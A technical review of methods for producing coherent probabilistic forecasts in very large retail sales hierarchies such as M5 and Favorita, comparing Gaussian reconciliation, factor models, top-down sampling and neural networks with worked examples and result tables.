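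Medians are also poor forecasts for some purposes. Predicting zero every day has a lower absolute error than predicting 0.25, but its expected squared error is 25% higher. The medians of 400 such products add up to zero, although the expected total is 100 units. The MASE results for car parts also favour medians and probably exaggerate the Gaussian loss there too. This does not apply to the upper series in M5, because a whole department rarely sells nothing, so their −23 reflects a real loss of accuracy.

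### Independent products give narrow totals

Suppose a department has 400 products whose sales each have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. If they are independent, total sales have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 20. If instead every pair of products has a correlation of just 0.05, because more customers come on some days than on others, the standard deviation rises to about 92. Assuming independence then gives a 90% interval of 367 to 433, while the correct one is about 249 to 551.

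Mixed conditioning then gives too much weight to the product forecasts. Suppose a direct forecast of the department has a mean of 440 and the correct standard deviation of 92. If Gaussian approximations are used for both this forecast and the sum of the product forecasts, the reconciled mean is about 402 and the standard deviation is less than 20, because the sum has a much narrower distribution. Bias in the product forecasts adds to the error. Azzimonti and colleagues note that forecasts for counts are usually biased and that their sums tend to be strongly biased.

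Top-down conditioning protects the totals from this, because their spread comes from the upper forecasts. But splitting each draw still requires the convolutions, which also assume independence. In the example, about half the draws from a correct forecast of the department would lie more than three standard deviations from the mean of the independent sum. Draws in the far tail may be impossible to split, because the calculated probability of such a total is zero.

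Even for the single store, the top-down function gave a warning about incoherence between the upper forecasts and the sums of the bottom ones. According to IDSIA's documentation, the current version replaces draws it cannot split with copies of the others, and its warnings are off by default. A user may therefore not notice that the function has removed the most extreme totals and made the upper distributions too narrow.

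The mismatch grows with the size of the hierarchy. With 4,000 products instead of 400, half the draws from a correct upper forecast would be more than nine standard deviations out. This would explain why the package worked on 3,049 products but failed on the complete M5 and Favorita hierarchies in the 2026 tests by Zambon and colleagues. Their new method drops the independence assumption and estimates the dependence between groups of products from past sales.

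## How far can closed-form approximations go in large hierarchies?

The Gaussian formula treats the estimated covariance matrix W as exact, and in a large hierarchy W is too big to store or estimate well. Approximations can address either problem without simulation, by adding uncertainty about W to the formula or by replacing W with something much smaller, such as a few common factors or a diagonal matrix.

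### Allowing for an uncertain W

Carrara and colleagues give W a probability distribution. Their method, called t-Rec, has five steps:

1. Fit a naive forecast to each series, seasonal or not depending on a test, and calculate the shrunk covariance matrix Ψ of its errors. This is the prior guess at W.
2. Describe the uncertainty about W with an inverse-Wishart distribution, a standard choice for covariance matrices. Its mean is Ψ, and its degrees of freedom, ν₀, express confidence in the guess.
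3. Update this distribution with the past errors of the actual base forecasts, which gives another inverse-Wishart distribution.
4. Average the base distribution N(ŷ, W) over all possible values of W. The result is a multivariate t, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian.
5. Condition on the series adding up, which gives another multivariate t with an explicit formula.

The prior counts as p = ν₀ − n − 1 extra dates of data. After T real dates, the mean of W is a weighted average of Ψ and the observed error covariance, with weights proportional to p and T. This resembles ordinary shrinkage, but the target includes the correlations between the naive forecasts' errors.

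The reconciled means are the ones MinT would give with this average W. The variances and covariances are MinT's multiplied by a single number, which follows from rearranging the paper's theorem:

(p + T + D²) / (p + T + n_u)

D² is the squared size of the incoherence relative to the size implied by W. For a single total, it is the squared gap divided by the gap's variance. If W is right, D² averages n_u and the multiplier is close to one. Larger gaps increase the multiplier, which widens every interval.

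In the two-store example, the stores' variances are 4 and 9, their forecasts sum to 30, and the forecast of their total has variance 12. With p = 4 and T = 16, a forecast of 36 for the total leaves a gap of 6, so D² is 36/25 = 1.44. The 95% interval for the total then extends 4.99 either side of the mean, compared with 4.90 under MinT. If the total's forecast is 60 instead, the gap is 30 and D² is 36. MinT's interval keeps the same width, but the new interval extends 8.06 either side, which is more than the 6.85 of the unreconciled forecast. Even so, it runs from 37.5 to 53.7 and contains neither 60 nor 30.

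Because the multiplier is shared, a large gap in one branch widens the intervals in every branch. Suppose there are ten independent families like this one, with p + T still 20. One family has a gap of 30, and the other nine have ordinary gaps with D² = 1 each. The total D² is then 45, and the variances of all ten families grow by a factor of 65/30, or about 2.2.

To choose ν₀, Carrara and colleagues predict the errors on each past date from those on all the other dates, and keep the value that gives the best predictions. Doing this directly would require inverting a new matrix for each date left out. But leaving out one date changes the matrix only slightly, so a standard identity lets them compute one inverse and derive the rest from it. With 111 series and 60 dates, the search took less than half a second on a laptop.

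They tested the method one step ahead on the same Australian and Swiss tourism data used to test MinT's intervals. The Swiss series count overnight stays in each canton. Its point forecasts were about as accurate as MinT's. The table shows the Australian results, with interval widths relative to those of the unreconciled intervals.

| Data and training length | 95% width, MinT | 95% width, t-Rec | 80% coverage, MinT | 80% coverage, t-Rec |
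|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, 55 months | 0.87 | 0.93 | 73% | 76% |
| Monthly, 110 months | 0.91 | 0.94 | 78% | 80% |
| Quarterly, 25 quarters | 0.95 | 1.11 | 69% | 76% |
| Quarterly, 40 quarters | 0.96 | 1.13 | 69% | 77% |

On the quarterly data, t-Rec widened the average interval, whereas MinT narrowed it, and the widening brought coverage much closer to 80%. On the Swiss data, t-Rec had a better 95% interval score than the unreconciled forecasts in every canton. A variant with a diagonal prior matrix also beat MinT but did worse than the full version, so part of the gain came from the naive forecasts' correlations.

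The method adds little computation to MinT but still needs a full n by n matrix. For M5, each candidate value of ν₀ would require another factorisation, taking about four minutes on the computer assumed earlier. The single number ν₀ would also have to set the level of confidence for all 918 million distinct entries of W. Carrara and colleagues acknowledge that the inverse-Wishart prior has limitations in high dimensions.

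The multiplier is a weighted average of one and D²/n_u. The weight on D²/n_u is n_u/(p + T + n_u), which grows with n_u. M5 has 12,350 upper series and 1,941 days, so with a weak prior this weight would be about 86%, and the width of every interval would depend mostly on how much the forecasts disagreed that day.

The worst-case approach of *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Robust Reconciliation* changes the forecast values instead of the interval widths. For longer horizons, t-Rec would need the covariance of errors several steps ahead. *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* reports that in one comparison of estimators for this covariance, the best was still a shrunk version of the one-step matrix.

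### Uncertain weights, updated online

Intervals can also widen with incoherence because the reconciliation weights are uncertain. Rønlev-Knudsen, Madsen and Møller (2026), in *Online forecast reconciliation using linear models*, estimate the weights by regressing the errors of the bottom forecasts on the incoherence. If x is today's incoherence, the reconciled covariance is

(1 + x'Px) SΣS'

where Σ is the covariance of the regression's errors and P measures uncertainty about the weights. A large gap magnifies any mistake in the weights, so it widens the intervals.

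The method keeps running sums instead of the whole history and discounts old data at each step. Rønlev-Knudsen and colleagues applied it to heat demand in three areas of Aarhus in Denmark, using 24 hourly values and their sums over 6, 12 and 24 hours. A discount factor of 0.995 an hour gives a memory of about 200 hours. Reconciliation reduced the root mean squared error for every area, level and horizon when the weights were updated hourly. With daily updates, the estimated variances became less stable and sometimes far exceeded the actual errors.

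The formula treats Σ as known, so it omits the uncertainty about Σ that t-Rec includes. It also needs a weight for every pair of bottom and upper series, which would be 377 million for M5.

### Replacing W with a few factors

In their 2024 paper, Hollyman and colleagues avoid the full matrix altogether. They write the covariance matrix of the bottom series as

ΔΣΔ' + D

where Σ is now the small covariance matrix of a few common factors. The loadings in Δ give each series' response to each factor, and the diagonal matrix D holds the variance specific to each series.

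Suppose one factor has a variance of 4, and two products have loadings of 0.5 and 0.8 and specific variances of 3 and 2. Their variances are 0.25 × 4 + 3 = 4 and 0.64 × 4 + 2 = 4.56, and their covariance is 0.5 × 0.8 × 4 = 1.6. For their sum, the loadings add up to 1.3 and the specific variances to 5, so the variance is 1.69 × 4 + 5 = 11.76. The same calculation gives the variance of any total without building the full covariance matrix.

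The number of stored values grows in proportion to the number of series instead of its square. The table assumes ten factors.

| Hierarchy | Bottom series | Full matrix | Factor form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian tourism | 304 | 92,416 | 3,444 |
| M5 | 30,490 | 930 million | 335,490 |
| Favorita | 161,480 | 26 billion | 1.8 million |
| Large retailer | 1 billion | 10¹⁸ | 11 billion |

For the large retailer, the factor form would take 88 GB in double precision, which fits in the memory of a large server.

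Here the forecaster chooses totals, such as the sales of whole stores, as the factors. Their past values are already known, whereas the earlier Gibbs sampler had to infer its factors by simulation. A small joint model forecasts these totals. Each bottom series has its own Kalman filter, which tracks its level, weekly pattern and loadings on the factors. Given the factors, the filters are independent and can run in parallel.

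Totals are less noisy than single products, so their models can adapt faster. For M5, the memory is about 100 days for the level of a factor, about 200 days for the level of a bottom series and about 330 days for the loadings.

The factor form leaves out any dependence that the factors do not capture. If a promotion for one brand of coffee takes sales from another, the model misses the negative correlation unless a factor captures it. Using totals as factors also counts some variation twice. If the factor is the sum of all the products, the product-specific parts must sum to zero, but a diagonal D treats them as independent. In the earlier example of 1,000 products, each has a variance of 100, of which 1 is common to all. Their total has a variance of 1,099,000, but the factor form with that total as its factor gives about 1,198,000, which is 9% too high. The error is larger when the common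 component is weaker.

### Adding outside forecasts

The factor model is only a starting point. West and Harrison's rule, with ρ set to 1, adds the base forecasts of ordinary reconciliation as outside forecasts. The covariances the rule needs are easy to calculate from the loadings.

In principle, each of M5's 42,840 forecasts would be used to revise every bottom series. For each bottom series, Hollyman and colleagues keep only its own forecast and those for the totals that contain it. M5 has twelve levels, so each bottom series has twelve revised forecasts to combine. This requires about 366,000 weights in total, compared with MinT's 1.3 billion. However, a forecast for one product can no longer be used to correct a related product directly.

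A regression learns the weights from forecasts made before the outcomes were known, which avoids MinT's usual bias towards overfitted models. The weights start near zero, so an outside forecast gains substantial weight only if it improves on the baseline. For the eight-level tourism data, each weight has a prior standard deviation of 6.25%. The regression uses both the upper and bottom series, and its weights change over time. For holiday trips to the north coast of New South Wales, the outside forecasts had little weight until 2010 and considerably more afterwards.

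Several approximations keep this step in closed form. The regression treats the baseline covariance matrix as known and ignores correlations between the errors of the revised forecasts. Apart from a common scaling, it changes only the variances of the bottom series, whereas exact reconciliation usually changes their covariances too. In the two-store example, leaving out the negative covariance would raise the total's variance from 6.24 to 9.12.

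### Results on M5

On a desktop computer with three graphics processors, a daily update of the baseline took about 2 seconds, and forecasts for the next 28 days took about 6. These timings exclude the reconciliation step and the outside forecasts, which came from automatic exponential smoothing refitted every week. Hollyman and colleagues describe these outside forecasts as extremely time consuming.

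The accuracy test covered forecasts one to seven days ahead over 176 weeks. The benchmark applied the same exponential smoothing to the bottom series and added up the forecasts, with a diagonal covariance matrix. The next table shows the published results, averaged over the seven days, as percentages of the benchmark's. Lower is better. The distribution score depends only on the mean and covariance, and for Gaussian forecasts it amounts to the log score.

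| Level | RMSE, baseline | RMSE, reconciled | Distribution score, baseline | Distribution score, reconciled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sales | 99 | 106 | 89 | 87 |
| Stores | 99 | 105 | 84 | 81 |
| Departments in each store | 101 | 105 | 86 | 81 |
| Products | 99 | 114 | 107 | 81 |
| Products in each store | 98 | 102 | 101 | 79 |

Hollyman and colleagues report that their models typically improve point accuracy by about 2% at the bottom level and that the reconciled forecasts beat the benchmark fairly consistently at the lower levels. In their tables, however, the baseline has the 2% gain, and the reconciled forecasts are 2% worse than the benchmark. The two row labels may have been swapped, because the paper's description of the upper levels also fits the opposite row. Until this is settled, the results do not show that reconciliation improved the point forecasts.

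The distribution score improves more clearly, by around 20% at most levels. As with the log scores on tourism, the percentage depends on the units of measurement, so only the direction of the change is informative.

The benchmark's distributional forecasts are also weak. Although its point forecasts beat 92.5% of the entries in the M5 accuracy competition, its diagonal covariance matrix makes the distributions of the totals too narrow. The baseline already scores better at the upper levels, probably because its factors let products rise and fall together. A fairer test would have included bottom-up forecasts with a shrunk covariance matrix, which did better than the diagonal version on national tourism data.

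At the bottom level, the baseline does no better than the benchmark, and the whole gain appears after reconciliation. The point forecasts there hardly differ and the covariances stay almost the same, so better variances are the most likely cause of the gain.

Hollyman and colleagues model only means and variances and leave intermittent series to future work. Their method therefore gives a usable distribution for a store's total sales, but not for most single products.

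### Splitting a hierarchy into parts

Even with factors, the regression requires inverting a large matrix, so Hollyman and colleagues reconcile the hierarchy in two stages. For a company with three divisions, each with three products, the first stage reconciles the company and the divisions, which gives a mean and covariance matrix for the divisions. The second stage treats these results as new outside forecasts and reconciles the products of each division separately.

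For M5, they split the hierarchy at the 70 store-department combinations, so each part has about 436 bottom series on average. If the parts were equal in size, inverting 70 small matrices would take about 1/4,900 of the work of inverting one matrix for all 30,490 series, and separate processors could invert them in parallel.

The result is not exactly optimal because the second stage cannot correct the first. If the product forecasts show that a division's total is too high, the weights at the top do not change. This seems to matter little on the tourism data, where splitting raised the one-quarter-ahead national RMSE from 81.6% to 82.0% of the benchmark's and slightly improved the log score. Hollyman and colleagues found no practical benefit from repeating the two stages.

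M5 is harder to split because each product's sales across all stores are spread over several of the 70 parts. The second stage uses the forecasts for these product totals, but its weights are not chosen to make the totals accurate. The reconciled forecasts still add up, but if the M5 tables are labelled correctly, this weighting could explain why the reconciled point forecasts were worst for product totals, at 114% of the benchmark's RMSE. Hollyman and colleagues suggest a third stage with one part per product but did not test it.

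*A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* shows that MinT can also be split exactly into one small problem per bottom series, without the loss from splitting in stages. Each problem combines n_u + 1 different forecasts of that series. Store A in the example has two: its own forecast of 10, with variance 4, and the total minus store B, 36 − 20 = 16, with variance 12 + 9 = 21. The best weights are 21/25 and 4/25, which give 10.96, the same as MinT.

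However, exact separation does not necessarily save time. M5 would need 30,490 separate problems, each with 12,351 forecasts. At 100 billion operations a second, solving them one by one would take about 53 hours, while factorising the single matrix in the Bayesian form of MinT would take about six seconds. The separate problems are easier to run in parallel, and the forecaster can regularise the weights of each series directly. The paper also proposes shrinking W towards a one-factor matrix instead of a diagonal one. The Gaussian formula could use such an estimate, but the paper covers only point forecasts.

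### A diagonal W and four billion values

The largest reconciliation problems so far use a diagonal W matrix. Wang, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Billions-Scale Forecast Reconciliation*, reconciled 4,185,173,500 forecast values for a large retailer. Most of these values are weekly forecasts for single items over an 18-month horizon, so the number of items is probably around 50 million. Other teams had supplied daily forecasts for product groups, monthly forecasts for product families, and daily and monthly forecasts for items grouped by whether a machine can sort them.

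The formula uses a matrix H with one row per constraint, so that Hŷ contains all the gaps:

ỹ = ŷ − WH'(HWH')⁻¹Hŷ

The problem is easier than its size suggests because the only matrix to invert, HWH', has one row and one column per constraint. There were 47,213 constraints, or one for about every 89,000 values, so even a dense version of this matrix would take up 18 GB. Favorita has far fewer values but about 140,000 upper series, each with its own constraint, and least squares with a diagonal W took 40 minutes on a laptop.

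Wang and colleagues used a cloud computer with 8 TB of memory. The formula took 17.2 minutes but left some forecasts negative, so they tried two iterative methods to remove the negative values. Alternating projections, which repeatedly sets negative values to zero and then restores the sums, took 388 minutes. Dykstra's algorithm, which also tracks its earlier corrections and is therefore guaranteed to approach the closest valid solution, took 489 minutes. Neither method removed the negative values completely, but both reduced their overall size by more than 99%.

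The formula cannot produce negative values when each value appears in only one constraint and its variance in W is proportional to its forecast, because reconciliation then multiplies all the parts of a total by the same positive factor. With forecasts of 10 and 20 for the stores and 36 for their total, both store forecasts rise by 9.1%, to 10.91 and 21.82. The large experiment had overlapping constraints and used variances proportional to the squared forecasts, so this guarantee did not apply.

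### What a distribution would still need

Wang and colleagues produce only point forecasts. They chose the weights by judgement, using 1 for the weekly item forecasts, 1,000 for the daily forecasts and 50,000 for the monthly ones, each divided by the squared forecast. Their W does not describe forecast errors, and the variances implied by the weights have no meaning because the overall scale of the weights is arbitrary.

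The choice of weights also affects the point forecasts. For one segment, the monthly forecasts by sorting type had an average error of 0.03%. Reconciliation raised the error to 0.82% because it moved the forecasts towards less accurate inputs. Giving more weight to the inputs that had been accurate reduced the error to 0.28%.

If W contained real error variances, the formula could provide a variance for every value even at this scale. The reconciled variance of value i is

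W_ii − W_ii² h_i'(HWH')⁻¹h_i

where h_i is the column of H for that value and has only a few nonzero entries. For store A in the example, this is 4 − 16/25 = 3.36, as before. The calculation needs the inverse of the 47,213-row matrix and a few operations per value. For the individual variances, then, the main obstacle is knowing the errors, not computing with them.

A diagonal W would still make the forecast distributions of the totals far too narrow, as it does in smaller hierarchies. For 89,000 items of equal size, each with an error standard deviation as large as its forecast, it would put the standard deviation of the total's error at only 0.3% of the total. A factor form for W would allow for shared errors and could keep storage manageable, but Wang and colleagues do not test one.

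The shape of the distribution is also missing, as it is from the factor method. A forecaster could estimate the shape by drawing samples and reconciling each one, but each non-negative draw would need its own iterative solution. At 388 minutes per draw, 1,000 draws of the four billion values would take about nine months on the same machine.

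## Can sampling be redesigned to handle hundreds of thousands of series?

The method that Zambon and colleagues published in 2026, e2eTD (short for end-to-end top-down), produces coherent draws for about 300,000 series on a laptop. It uses the Gaussian formula for the upper series, where sales are large and smooth, and sampling for the products, where they are small counts. Because it splits totals that are already fixed, it never has to search for draws that satisfy thousands of constraints at once. It has five steps:

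1. Choose a small set of upper series that together cover every bottom series. For M5, these are the 154 totals down to the level of departments in each store. For Favorita, they are 848 totals down to product families in each city. Each set is about 0.3% of its hierarchy.
2. Forecast each of these series separately with exponential smoothing, using extra variables for holidays, promotions and similar events.
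3. Reconcile the forecasts with the Gaussian formula and draw joint values for the lowest of the chosen series. Round the draws and set negative ones to zero.
4. Split each draw at random among the bottom series beneath it, in line with past sales.
5. Add up the bottom draws to get every other series.

No model forecasts the bottom series. Their trends and weekly patterns come entirely from the upper forecasts.

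### Splitting a draw

The splitting uses a binary tree of products, as in top-down conditioning. e2eTD adds up each group's past sales and fits a distribution to the sums, so the fitted variance reflects any tendency of its products to sell together. Combining product forecasts as if they were independent would miss this.

At each branch, the algorithm has a total of z units to divide between a left and a right half. If π(j, k) is the fitted probability that the left half sells j units and the right half k on the same day, the left half receives j units with probability

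π(j, z − j) / Σ π(k, z − k)

where the sum runs over k from 0 to z. Suppose the total is 3, and the halves usually sell 2 units and 1 unit a day. If they are independent Poisson variables, the probability of selling 2 and 1 is 0.271 × 0.368 = 0.0996. The four possible splits have a combined probability of 0.224, so this split gets 0.0996/0.224 = 44%. The other columns of the table show how the result changes with different distributions.

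| Left, right | Poisson, independent | Negative binomial, independent | Poisson, positively dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3 | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| 1, 2 | 22% | 20% | 15% |
| 2, 1 | 44% | 30% | 64% |
| 3, 0 | 30% | 40% | 19% |

The algorithm picks one of these splits at random and continues down the tree. In both independent cases, the left half receives two thirds of the units on average, whatever the total. If the forecast is 30 units, the left half would receive about 20, so a rise in the upper forecast passes down to the products.

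The algorithm uses a Poisson distribution for a half whose past sales have a variance no greater than their mean, and a negative binomial otherwise. In the table, the negative binomials have variances twice their means, which makes lopsided splits more likely. A day's weight in the fit halves for every 28 days of age, so even with the 1,941 days of M5, each fit is about as precise as one based on 81 equally weighted days.

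A Plackett copula, which has a single parameter θ, links the two halves. They are independent if θ is 1 and tend to rise and fall together if θ is larger. The last column uses a θ of 4, which for continuous variables corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.43. A total of 3 is then more likely to be the usual mix of 2 and 1.

M5 needs about 30,000 of these joint distributions, so the fitting has to be fast. Zambon and colleagues fit each one by matching the means and variances of past sales and calculating θ from the rank correlation. In a simulation, this method was about a hundred times faster than maximum likelihood and gave nearly identical estimates. For M5, fitting takes a few seconds instead of tens of minutes.

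Two further shortcuts leave the forecast distribution unchanged. First, the algorithm calculates the probabilities once for each distinct total, as top-down conditioning does, but it also pools the draws for all 28 forecast days because the fitted distributions are the same every day. Second, it can split different departments in parallel on separate processor cores. The draws stay in their original order, so the departments keep the dependence they had after reconciliation.

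### Accuracy on M5 and Favorita

Zambon and colleagues held out the last 28 days of each dataset and scored nine quantiles with pinball loss, scaled by the error of a naive forecast. They weighted the M5 series by revenue and the Favorita series equally. Of the five comparison methods, the first uses all past days as draws, and the second uses only those on the same weekday. The third is least squares reconciliation with a diagonal W. The fourth splits exponential smoothing forecasts in fixed proportions, draws each bottom series independently and adds up the draws. The fifth is a neural network, HINT. The table gives the average score over all levels and the score for the bottom level, and lower is better.

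| Method | M5, all levels | M5, bottom | Favorita, all levels | Favorita, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e2eTD | 0.164 | 0.272 | 0.183 | 0.231 |
| Past days | 0.450 | 0.312 | 0.215 | 0.238 |
| Past days, same weekday | 0.436 | 0.310 | 0.196 | 0.244 |
| Least squares, diagonal W | 0.300 | 0.410 | 0.251 | 0.375 |
| Fixed proportions, independent draws | 0.215 | 0.306 | 0.236 | 0.242 |
| HINT | 0.283 | 0.289 | 0.277 | 0.504 |

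e2eTD has the best score in every column, but the size of its lead on M5 depends on how the levels are averaged. Nine of the twelve levels consist of the 154 series that it forecasts directly, so those few series determine three quarters of the average. On the other three levels, which contain the products, e2eTD averages 0.294 and HINT 0.296.

e2eTD's lead is smaller on Favorita. For the company total, it scored 0.112, and past days with the same weekday scored 0.114. At the bottom level, it was only 3% better than using all past days as draws, which takes half a minute. Its advantage was slightly larger at the 97.5% quantile (0.213 against 0.224), which matters for stock levels, but the past days were marginally better at the 99.5% quantile.

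Zambon and colleagues calculate that e2eTD would have come 11th of 892 teams in the M5 Uncertainty competition. This comparison is more demanding than the one with the five rivals, since many of the teams built models specifically for these data. However, the teams had to submit their forecasts before the outcomes were public, whereas e2eTD came years later. Zambon and colleagues also tested their own method. They used a single 28-day period for each dataset, so it is unclear how much the ranking would vary from month to month.

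#### Was the closed-form rival too weak?

The least squares method started from seasonal naive forecasts, which repeat the sales from a week earlier, while e2eTD used exponential smoothing with information about holidays and promotions. Zambon and colleagues explain that better models would have been too slow for hundreds of thousands of series. With their software, the 154 upper series of M5 took 193 seconds, and at that rate all 42,840 series would take about 15 hours.

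Other software is much faster. Sprangers, Mergenthaler Canseco and colleagues (2026), in *The Nixtlaverse*, a description of open-source forecasting libraries, fitted exponential smoothing to all 30,490 bottom series of M5 in 691 seconds, without the extra variables. The point forecasts, summed up the hierarchy, had a revenue-weighted error of 0.673, compared with 0.847 for seasonal naive. They also reconciled forecasts for all 42,840 series with sparse matrices, after methods that stored every zero had run out of memory. A stronger closed-form baseline was therefore feasible on M5, and the published test overstates the advantage of e2eTD over the Gaussian formula.

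Better base forecasts would probably not have closed the whole gap. The formula would still have given slow-selling products a Gaussian distribution, and a diagonal W would still have ignored dependence between series. e2eTD also scored 0.194 on M5 without the extra variables, much better than the 0.300 for least squares.

### Which parts of the method matter?

Zambon and colleagues also changed one part of e2eTD at a time. The table shows the change in the pinball score, and a positive figure means the forecasts got worse.

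| Change | M5, all levels | M5, bottom | Favorita, all levels | Favorita, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the two halves as independent | −0.6% | +0.4% | +4.7% | +2.4% |
| Skip the Gaussian reconciliation | +8.8% | +0.6% | +7.3% | +0.3% |
| Forecast fewer upper series | +2.8% | +0.3% | +0.9% | 0.0% |
| Leave out the extra variables | +18.3% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.1% |
| Use ARIMA instead of exponential smoothing | +1.7% | +0.1% | +1.7% | 0.0% |

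The Gaussian formula is worth including here because it takes half a second on M5 and 15 seconds on Favorita, and leaving it out makes the average score 7–9% worse.

The bottom-level scores hardly depend on the upper-level forecasts. Without the extra variables, the score for total M5 sales rose from 0.074 to 0.128, but the bottom-level score rose by only 0.7%. For a single product in a single store, random variation in daily sales and in the split probably outweighs any error in the total.

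The copula makes almost no difference on M5. For the total sales of each product across all stores, the forecasts were better without it (0.314 against 0.323). Zambon and colleagues suggest that the extra variables in the upper forecasts already explain much of the dependence in M5.

On Favorita, the copula appears to help, but part of the gain is hard to explain. Splitting a draw cannot change its total, so the copula should have no effect on the levels that e2eTD forecasts directly. On M5, the scores at those levels are identical with and without the copula, but on Favorita the score for the company total is 0.112 with it and 0.117 without. The independent version may have failed to split some of the largest draws, as happened with top-down conditioning. If so, the 4.7% gain would partly reflect the loss of those draws.

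None of these tests checks the main assumption, that each product's share of sales is stable. The 28-day weighting adapts slowly, so a product that a shop stopped selling four weeks ago still gets about half its former share. The split also ignores the day of the week and current promotions. For Favorita, a promotion on one brand of coffee raises the forecast for the whole product family, but the method divides the increase among all the family's products according to their past shares. Zambon and colleagues propose forecasting the shares of products whose sales have a strong pattern of their own, but have not yet done so.

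### Where the time goes

The table breaks down e2eTD's median running times, 4.5 minutes for M5 and 17.4 for Favorita, by step. The figures are in seconds.

| Step | M5 | Favorita |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the upper series | 192.8 | 107.8 |
| Reconciling them | 0.5 | 14.8 |
| Splitting the draws | 51.9 | 632.0 |
| Adding up and finding quantiles | 18.3 | 286.1 |

On M5, forecasting takes most of the time. Favorita has more upper series to forecast, but their histories are much shorter, so forecasting is faster and splitting takes the longest.

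Zambon and colleagues cite an estimate that a single large retailer may need about a billion forecasts for products in stores, updated daily or weekly. At Favorita's rate, splitting draws for a billion bottom series would take the laptop 45 days. But the algorithm splits each upper series independently, so a thousand such machines could in principle finish in just over an hour. Choosing fewer upper series also reduces forecasting time. With 56 instead of 154 on M5, the average score was only 2.8% worse.

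### Neural networks that produce coherent draws

A neural network can learn from all the series together. It takes their recent history and returns the parameters of a forecast distribution, and training adjusts its weights to improve a score on past data. If the network is designed to produce only coherent forecasts, they need no separate reconciliation step.

An early example is HierE2E, which Rangapuram and colleagues published in 2021. Négiar, Olivares and colleagues explain in *CLOVER* (2023) that HierE2E gives each series in the hierarchy an independent Gaussian distribution, samples from them and projects each draw onto values that add up. A Gaussian draw is a mean plus a standard deviation times a random number, so software can calculate how a small change in either parameter would affect the projected draw and its score. Training can therefore take the projection into account. This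 technique requires continuous distributions, so the draws are not whole numbers.

Das, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Dirichlet Proportions Model for Hierarchically Coherent Probabilistic Forecasting*, anticipated the top-down part of e2eTD. Their model learns a distribution for the grand total and random proportions for splitting each parent's value among its children. Because the proportions are continuous, the model suits small counts less well. Zambon and colleagues also note that the published tests used reduced versions of M5 and Favorita.

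#### Poisson mixtures

Olivares, Meetei and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Hierarchical Forecasting with Deep Poisson Mixtures*, avoid projection. Their network describes the future as a weighted mixture of scenarios. In each scenario, the bottom series are independent Poisson variables, so any sum of them is also a Poisson variable, whose rate is the sum of their rates.

Suppose a quiet day and a busy day are equally likely. Two products have sales rates of 1 and 2 on a quiet day, and 3 and 6 on a busy one. Their total then has a rate of 3 or 9 with equal probability, so we can compute its distribution without simulation. Sales of the two products are independent within each kind of day, but their overall correlation is 0.41 because both products sell more on busy days.

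To handle many series, Olivares and colleagues train the network on one group of series at a time and assume that scenarios with the same weight in different groups belong together. They call this assumption somewhat unsatisfactory as a statistical model. They also warn that a few hundred scenarios may be too few to describe a joint distribution of many series.

The Favorita test covered 371,312 series in 4,036 separate hierarchies, one for each product, with 92 series in each. The upper series were a product's sales by city, by state and for the whole country, and no series combined sales of different products. The network scored 8.1% better than the next best method on this test. The test shows that the network can process hundreds of thousands of series, but not that it can forecast the sales of a whole store.

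CLOVER replaces the scenarios with common factors, much like the factor form of W, except that the network produces new loadings for each forecast. It samples only the bottom series, sets negative values to zero and sums the results up the hierarchy. Négiar and colleagues report a score 28% better than the Poisson mixture's on the same kind of Favorita hierarchies. They used only five factors there because GPU memory limited the number. The largest single hierarchy in their tests had 555 series.

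Two networks differ in how strictly they enforce the sums. *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints* (2025) keeps exact projection. It uses the same base network as HierE2E and compares its results with HierE2E's. *CoRe* (2025) adds a penalty for incoherence during training, so its draws add up only approximately.

#### HINT on the large hierarchies

*Hierarchically Coherent Multivariate Mixture Networks* (Olivares, Luo and colleagues, 2023) introduces HINT, which combines a standard forecasting network with a mixture of Gaussians and then reconciles the draws. Like the Poisson mixture, HINT trains on small batches of series and never stores a full covariance matrix, so the memory needed for the distribution depends on the batch size. The original tests used five datasets with at most 555 series.

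For the 2026 comparison, Zambon and colleagues replaced HINT's Gaussian components with ten Poisson components and wrote their own code to add up the draws for Favorita. HINT took 2.0 minutes on M5 and 3.8 on Favorita, less time than e2eTD on both. But it was the only method that used the laptop's graphics processor, so the times are not directly comparable.

On M5, HINT had the best score for total sales of each product (0.312, against 0.323 for e2eTD) and tied with e2eTD for products in each state. It was much worse for the company total (0.268 against 0.074). One reason may be that it has only ten components. If a component has expected total sales of 40,000 units, its Poisson standard deviation is only 200 units, or 0.5%. The forecast for the total then consists of ten narrow peaks, with almost no probability between them unless they lie close together.

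Biased bottom-level forecasts could also be responsible, because their errors add up when the forecasts are summed. Sprangers and colleagues tested NHITS, the network inside this version of HINT, on M5 without the mixture. Of the five methods they compared, it had the lowest average error on single series, but its forecasts added up to only 66–70% of actual sales. That version was trained to minimise absolute error, which favours forecasts of zero for slow-selling products. HINT's mixture has a different training objective, so its bias may be smaller.

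HINT came last on Favorita, and its bottom-level score of 0.504 was more than twice the score from using past days as draws. Zambon and colleagues suggest that the network had too many series and too short a history to learn from. The amount of training may also matter. Sprangers and colleagues kept training time under 17 seconds, even for all the bottom series of M5, by limiting training to 1,000 steps, but with a fixed limit the network trains on each series less often as the number of series grows. Zambon and colleagues do not report how the Favorita result changes with longer training or a larger graphics processor, so the result is weak evidence about what neural networks could achieve at this scale.
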